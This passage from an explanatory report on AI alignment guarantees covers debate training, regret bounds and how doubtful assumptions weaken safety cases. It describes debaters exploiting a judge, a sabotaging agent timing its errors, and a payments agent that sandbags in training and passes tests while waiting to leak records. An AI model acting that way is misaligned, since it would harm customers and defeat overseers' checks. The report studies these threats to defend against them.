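Kenton and colleagues also checked whether training had settled. A steady win rate is poor evidence of this, because both players may be changing at the same pace, so they matched each version of Alice against slightly earlier and slightly later versions of Bob. Alice seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training and Bob after about 25%, and the two did not cycle through the same strategies. This is the kind of evidence the first claim needs, but comparing neighbouring versions can only show a local equilibrium. The same network could learn to be right 77.3% of the time, but it reached only 74.7% through debate. The experiment doesn't show whether training missed a better strategy or the judge didn't reward it.

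The result also depended on a word limit for Bob. In preliminary runs without one, he wrote at great length and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long criticisms. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which Alice's accuracy rose even though the critic was winning with unfounded objections. When Kenton and colleagues trained Bob on the true answers, he learned to recognise wrong solutions but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth, whereas the theory assumes that a debater who has found a flaw can get the judge to see it.

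In a more encouraging test, Alice was instructed to give wrong answers. At first she did, once adding "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer", but training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. Such an instruction is a mild form of misalignment, though, and a model that had learned to mislead might be harder to correct.

Two further studies looked at judges without training any debaters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. Debate made the judge's verdicts more accurate in three pairs, mainly because the judge endorsed fewer wrong answers, and made no difference in the other two. It helped only if the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's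 claims instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues present this as a test of only one thing the safety case needs.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The share of right choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Reading only one side did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may have been due to chance.

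That is good evidence that debate helps people, but guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and a judge who is wrong 42% of the time is far less reliable than the theorems assume. Judges in the protocols with guarantees answer much smaller questions, so they should do better. The results for AI judges are more worrying, since training needs far more verdicts than people can give and so has to rely on AI judges.

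### Where the remaining errors fall

Suppose the first three claims are true and the research agent errs in at most 0.1% of its actions. If the agent wants to cause harm, its remaining errors will be the ones the debates can't catch, and it may be able to choose when to make them. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error has the worst possible result, and ask how many bad actions it would take to cause a disaster.

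Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each session in the data centre, and sabotage succeeds if ten of them are bad. At an error rate of 0.1%, the agent makes one error per session on average. If the errors are random and independent, the chance of ten or more in a session is about one in nine million. But if the agent can choose when to make errors, it can make none in nine sessions and ten in the tenth. Its average error rate is still 0.1%, but sabotage succeeds in one session out of ten.

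An average of one error per session guarantees a limit of one in ten, and no lower. To lower the limit to one in a million, the company would have to either achieve an error rate of one in 100 million or show that the error rate stays low within every session. Resetting the data centre helps because it prevents the agent from leaving notes for later sessions. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of one model might still coordinate without communicating, because they reason alike.

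With the payments agent, one bad change is enough to cause the disaster, so an error rate can't rule it out, whether or not the errors are random.

### Many small decisions or one irreversible one

The third and fourth claims hold only in what Christiano calls a low-stakes setting, where a few decisions can do only a little damage. The company runs a debate on every answer or action and regularly retrains the agent on the results. If conditions change and the agent starts to make mistakes, the next round of training corrects them before they together do much damage.

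Buhl and colleagues express this as a regret bound that compares the agent with a fully aligned one. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, T the total number of decisions, and ε the error rate that debate training leaves. Up to a constant factor, the average loss per decision is then at most

ρ × (k/√T + ε)

The first term shrinks over time as retraining corrects errors, but the second doesn't, because retraining relies on the same debates and can't correct errors they don't reveal.

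The payments agent makes 67,600 changes a year, and the square root of that is 260. If the company retrains it after every ten changes and ε is 0.1%, the bound after a year is about 3.9% of ρ, taking the constant factor as 1. If the worst a change can do is spoil an internal report, at a cost of £50, the average loss is at most about £2 per change. If a change can expose the whole database, at a cost of £50 million, the bound is about £2 million per change, which is too high to offer any protection. Retraining can't help customers whose records are already public. An agent could also behave well through years of retraining while it waits for a change that lets it do serious harm.

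Buhl and colleagues have two tentative ideas for such settings. A company could hold the debates before anyone carries out the proposed actions, so that it can still correct mistakes. They think this might rescue the third claim but not fully rescue the fourth. They also suggest that people may be less likely to misjudge more harmful actions. That is plausible for accidents, since a change that plainly publishes the database would alarm any reviewer, but less so for an agent that looks for harmful changes that seem harmless.

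They also argue that some important work is low-stakes if the company arranges it carefully. For example, an isolated research agent might help solve alignment for later systems that can't be isolated. The payments company could similarly let its agent edit only code that never handles customer data, but it would then have no guarantee for the changes that worry it most.

### Higher confidence instead of a guarantee

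In 2026 Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that any method in use for supervising AI beyond human ability would work at scale. His toy setting is a mathematical model of an AI that has many superhuman rules of thumb and often finds answers it can't explain. The newer debate theorems are compatible with his claim because they need extra assumptions, such as stable arguments or subclaims that the honest debater can answer. Experiments don't settle the matter either. Irving said that current models manage only a couple of turns of debate before their accuracy decays, whereas people can keep going for hours, so today's results come from a very different situation.

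Resolution, where Irving is chief scientist, brings together researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies how networks learn. It says it aims for "higher confidence" and expects to fall well short of proving that a superintelligent system is safe. Asymptotic guarantees exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not plan to prove any for networks. It wants to prove theorems that make assumptions about the training process, then change how developers train models to bring those assumptions closer to the truth. Its founders value one proof as highly as a thousand experiments, and a "pseudo-proof" as highly as several hundred. They give no basis for these numbers, and a proof's value depends on how close its assumptions are to the truth.

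An unfinished argument can still count as evidence. UK AISI suggests combining the debate argument with others, such as tests that tempt a model to misbehave or studies of its internal workings, and thinks that several independent arguments might make a decent case even if each has flaws. If three arguments each have a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8% if they fail independently, but 20% if they always fail together.

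Whether the three arguments fail together may depend on what kind of problem alignment is. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Edmund Lau's write-up of an October 2025 talk by Irving, describes two possible worlds. In "Basinland", training that starts close enough to good behaviour tends to move closer, and partial solutions add up. In "Adversaria", a capable system finds and exploits every gap between what people specified and what they meant, and partial solutions can create false confidence. Irving doesn't claim to know which world we are in. In Adversaria, a payments agent aiming to leak records might hold back in debate training, behave well in tests and choose its one bad change carefully, so a single hidden aim would defeat all three arguments.

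## How doubtful assumptions weaken a guarantee

The deployment bound limits the probability that a change by the payments agent exposes a record, if the mathematical model behind the bound is right. To know its actual risk, the company also has to allow for the chance that the model is wrong. Every guarantee has assumptions, so knowing the actual risk under any guarantee means allowing for the chance that its assumptions are wrong.

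### Risk when the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied reports that put tiny probabilities on catastrophes, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. Such a report gives the probability of harm if its argument is sound. Let A mean that the argument and all its assumptions hold. The actual probability is then

P(harm) = P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(harm | not A) × P(not A)

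where P(harm | A) means the probability of harm if A is true.

Suppose the company has a proof that a change exposes a record with probability at most one in a billion. It thinks there is a 2% chance that one of the proof's assumptions fails, and a 10% chance of an exposure if that happens. The chance of an exposure through a failed assumption is then 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2%, which is two million times the proved limit.

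| Proved bound | Chance that an assumption fails | Chance of harm if it does | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Zero | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| One in a million | 2% | 10% | 0.2001% |
| One in a billion | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| One in a billion | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 2% | 10% | 10% |

Halving the doubt about the assumptions halves the risk, whereas a stronger proof hardly changes it. Correcting for this doubt matters only for very strong guarantees, as the bottom row shows. For these guarantees, doubt is more likely to raise the estimated risk than to lower it, because when an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher.

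The chance of harm if an assumption fails is usually the hardest number to estimate, but the company can work backwards from the risk it would accept. If the assumption has a 2% chance of being false, keeping the total risk below one in a million requires the chance of harm after a failure to be below one in 20,000. That is plausible if a separate system would catch the exposure, but not if an attacker is looking for the failed assumption, because the chance of harm is then close to 100%.

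Ord and colleagues apply the formula to their own paper. In one of their examples, the formula raises a reported risk from one in a billion to one in a million. Even someone who is 90% sure that the paper's reasoning is wrong should put the risk at about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

### Errors in theory, model and calculation

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and each has failed in the past. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because physicists didn't yet know about radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from within. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999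 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric.

Machine-checked proofs mainly reduce doubt about the calculation. Suppose the payments company is 99.9% sure of its theory, 98% sure of its model and 99% sure of a handwritten proof. Multiplying these gives a P(A) of 96.9%. A perfect proof checker would raise this to 97.9%, and nearly all the remaining doubt would be about the model.

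Careful experts make such errors more often than one time in a billion. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. RHIC, an American particle collider, ran for five years before Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in its safety report. The report counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. In alignment theory, the theorem about prover-estimator debate needed a correction in 2026.

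Ord and colleagues consider independent replication the most effective way to remove such errors. Alignment research seems to have little of it. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. Because the sample was so small, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could still be as high as 28%.

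### The union bound for a chain of claims

Many safety arguments hold only if every claim in them is true. The probability that at least one claim is false is at most the sum of the claims' separate probabilities of being false, a result called the union bound. The sum can be too high because it counts cases with two false claims twice. The bound holds whether or not the errors are related.

One estimate in RHIC's safety report put the risk at less than two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be at most 0.3%. Even a single step's chance of error would be much larger than the reported risk. For the total chance of error to be as low as one in a million, each step's chance would have to be about one in 30 million.

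The debate safety case is a chain of four claims. If each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that the argument fails is at most 20%, the sum of the four chances. For longer chains, this bound can become useless. Thirty such claims give a bound of 150%, but no probability can exceed 100% anyway.

### Combining safeguards

Safeguards work the other way round from a chain, since one working safeguard is enough to prevent harm. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 uses. If the company can't rule out that they always fail together, it can claim only one in 100. Related failures therefore have opposite effects on the two structures:

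| How failures are related | Chain of four claims, each 5% doubtful, breaks | Two safeguards, each failing 1% of the time, both fail |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 20% | 0% |
| They are independent | 18.5% | 0.01% |
| They always coincide | 5% | 1% |

A rare shared cause of failure can remove most of the benefit of a second safeguard. Suppose the company's filter and its AI reviewer both use the same list of which fields contain customer data, and an error in the list makes both fail in one use out of 1,000. Even if this error causes only a tenth of each safeguard's failures and the rest are independent, the two fail together about once in 925 uses, nearly eleven times as often as if all their failures were independent.

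Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, explains that the protection systems of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, measure different things, such as electric currents and stray particles, which makes some shared failures less likely. But several of these systems may rely on the same equipment to remove the beam, so engineers have to examine the whole path from sensor to response before they treat two systems as independent.

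*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment methods against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as collusion between AI systems. It found that training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model share almost all their weaknesses. A company that combines these three methods may therefore gain little extra safety.

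Dung and Mai found only one clear weakness shared by debate and representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Both may fail if the model generalises from its alignment training in a dangerous way. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They credit debate with uncovering deceptive models because of a theorem about honest strategies, but models may never learn those strategies in training.

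Sometimes engineers can multiply probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers pairing an ordinary safeguard with one so simple that it may be perfect. The filter, with its proof, could be the simple one. Suppose the AI reviewer misses one exposure in 100 and there is a 2% chance that the filter has any flaw. If the filter is perfect, the pair never fails. If it is flawed, the company can assume the worst, that the filter fails whenever the reviewer does. The probability that an exposure gets past both is then at most 1% × 2%, or one in 5,000.

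Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues explain in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* that this deals with dependence between the failures themselves, but an assessor's doubts about the two safeguards may still be related. For example, if the list of customer fields is wrong, the filter has a flaw, and the tests that gave the reviewer's 1% used the same wrong list. If the reviewer misses every exposure in that case, the probability is 2%, a hundred times the calculated bound.

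Separate arguments for the same conclusion can also act as safeguards for one another. Ord and colleagues describe three arguments that the LHC would not create a dangerous black hole:

- Several physical theories imply that any such black hole would decay at once.
- A stable one could be dangerous only if it quickly lost its electric charge, which current physics suggests it couldn't do.
- Black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

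The third argument draws on astronomical observations, so it can still hold if the theory behind the first is wrong. Ord and colleagues thought the arguments together were much stronger than any one alone, but they still wanted more work on the chance that all of them were flawed.

### Hardness assumptions that failed in 2026

Some guarantees depend on a hardness assumption, a claim that no method can solve a certain problem quickly. Researchers usually believe such a claim because many people have tried to find a fast method and failed. In 2026, AI models helped to refute or weaken several hardness assumptions.

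The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method has a lower exponent. A similar hypothesis put the lowest possible exponent at 3 for all-pairs shortest paths, the task of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both hypotheses by achieving exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm and verified the main results in Lean.

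Both 3SUM and shortest paths can be translated into a certain problem about triangles in networks, so the triangle problem would be hard if either hypothesis was true. Many researchers therefore regarded it as one of the most reliably hard problems in the field. But the same translations meant that one fast algorithm for a version of the triangle problem refuted both hypotheses at once, along with several related ones.

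Theorems of the form "if 3SUM is hard, so is this other problem" are still true, but they no longer give a reason to think the other problem is hard. The refutation doesn't extend to every hardness assumption. Alman and Vassilevska Williams list two well-known problems that their algorithm does not speed up, including deciding whether a logical formula can be true. Undetectable backdoors rest on assumptions other than the hardness of 3SUM.

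How much a failed assumption matters depends on how badly it fails. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% less than n², so a guarantee that needed 3SUM to take roughly n² steps in practice would hardly change. The refutation is more worrying as evidence about how far to trust long-standing assumptions. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different fast algorithm in about five pages, using simple subtraction tricks. Researchers had failed for decades to find a fast algorithm, even though a simple one existed.

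In one case from cryptography, the assumption failed badly. HAWK, a candidate for a US government standard, is a digital signature scheme, which is a method of proving who sent a message. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, after HAWK had survived two years of expert review. For the smallest key size, the expected number of steps in an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, the time needed fell from 585 years to less than five minutes. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack doesn't work on the other candidates.

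In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in cryptographic methods that the internet relies on (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they have existed as long as the methods have. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the US government's standards for quantum-resistant cryptography are unaffected. The statement doesn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell which guarantees depend on the flawed methods.

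If the payments company's filter identifies callers by their digital signatures, an attacker who can forge signatures can pose as a permitted caller and get the records, even though the proof about the filter is still true. If 1,000 companies use the same signature scheme, a 2% doubt about its mathematics means a 2% chance that all of them have the same weakness, whereas a 2% failure rate would mean that about 20 of them are vulnerable.

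According to Anthropic and OpenAI, people come to trust cryptographic systems that survive repeated attempts to break them. The evidence for a hardness assumption is therefore a record of failed attacks, and its strength depends on how capable the attackers were. Failed attacks from before AI models could do cryptographic research are weaker evidence that a system will withstand today's attackers.

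### Safety cases as a way to find gaps

A safety case can collect doubtful assumptions in one place, but engineers disagree about whether AI researchers use safety cases properly. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that safety cases for AI alignment have departed from the engineering practice that was supposed to justify them. In established industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. Alignment safety cases mostly argue that a finished system is safe to deploy because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, and testing is only one part of the argument for their safety.

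Feakins and colleagues also find the analysis of hazards inconsistent. One influential framework considers only harms on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths, which leaves it unclear whether a system with the wrong goal counts as a hazard before it does that much damage. They warn of "paper safety", where a safety case just confirms a decision someone has already made.

Timing matters most for doubtful assumptions, because an assumption can be true on the day of deployment and false a month later. In 2008 an electrical fault at the LHC released several tonnes of helium, at a rate well above the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis. Sakharov describes how engineers then revised the analysis and the protection. A safety case that ends at deployment doesn't allow for such a revision. The debate safety case handles this better because it makes claims about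 training and requires further training while the agent is in use.

Even an incomplete safety case can help people find what is missing. UK AISI said in 2024 that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time. It proposed sketches instead, to map uncertainties and open problems, and argued that holes are easier to find in a detailed sketch than in a high-level argument. Feakins and colleagues agree that building the argument helps people notice gaps. They also recommend hazard logs, which record each hazard and can be linked to the actions needed to reduce it.

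The payments company could use the union bound to decide which gap to work on. Suppose its safety case relies on a proof checker (0.1% doubt), a list of customer fields (5%), a model of its suppliers (10%) and the judgement of human reviewers (30%). The total doubt is then at most 45.1%. A perfect proof checker would lower this limit to 45%, while halving the doubt about the reviewers would lower it to 30.1%. These figures would have to come from expert judgement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) regard such judgement as inevitable in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, because engineers can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true. But even if the estimate for the reviewers were double the correct figure, they would still be the largest source of doubt.
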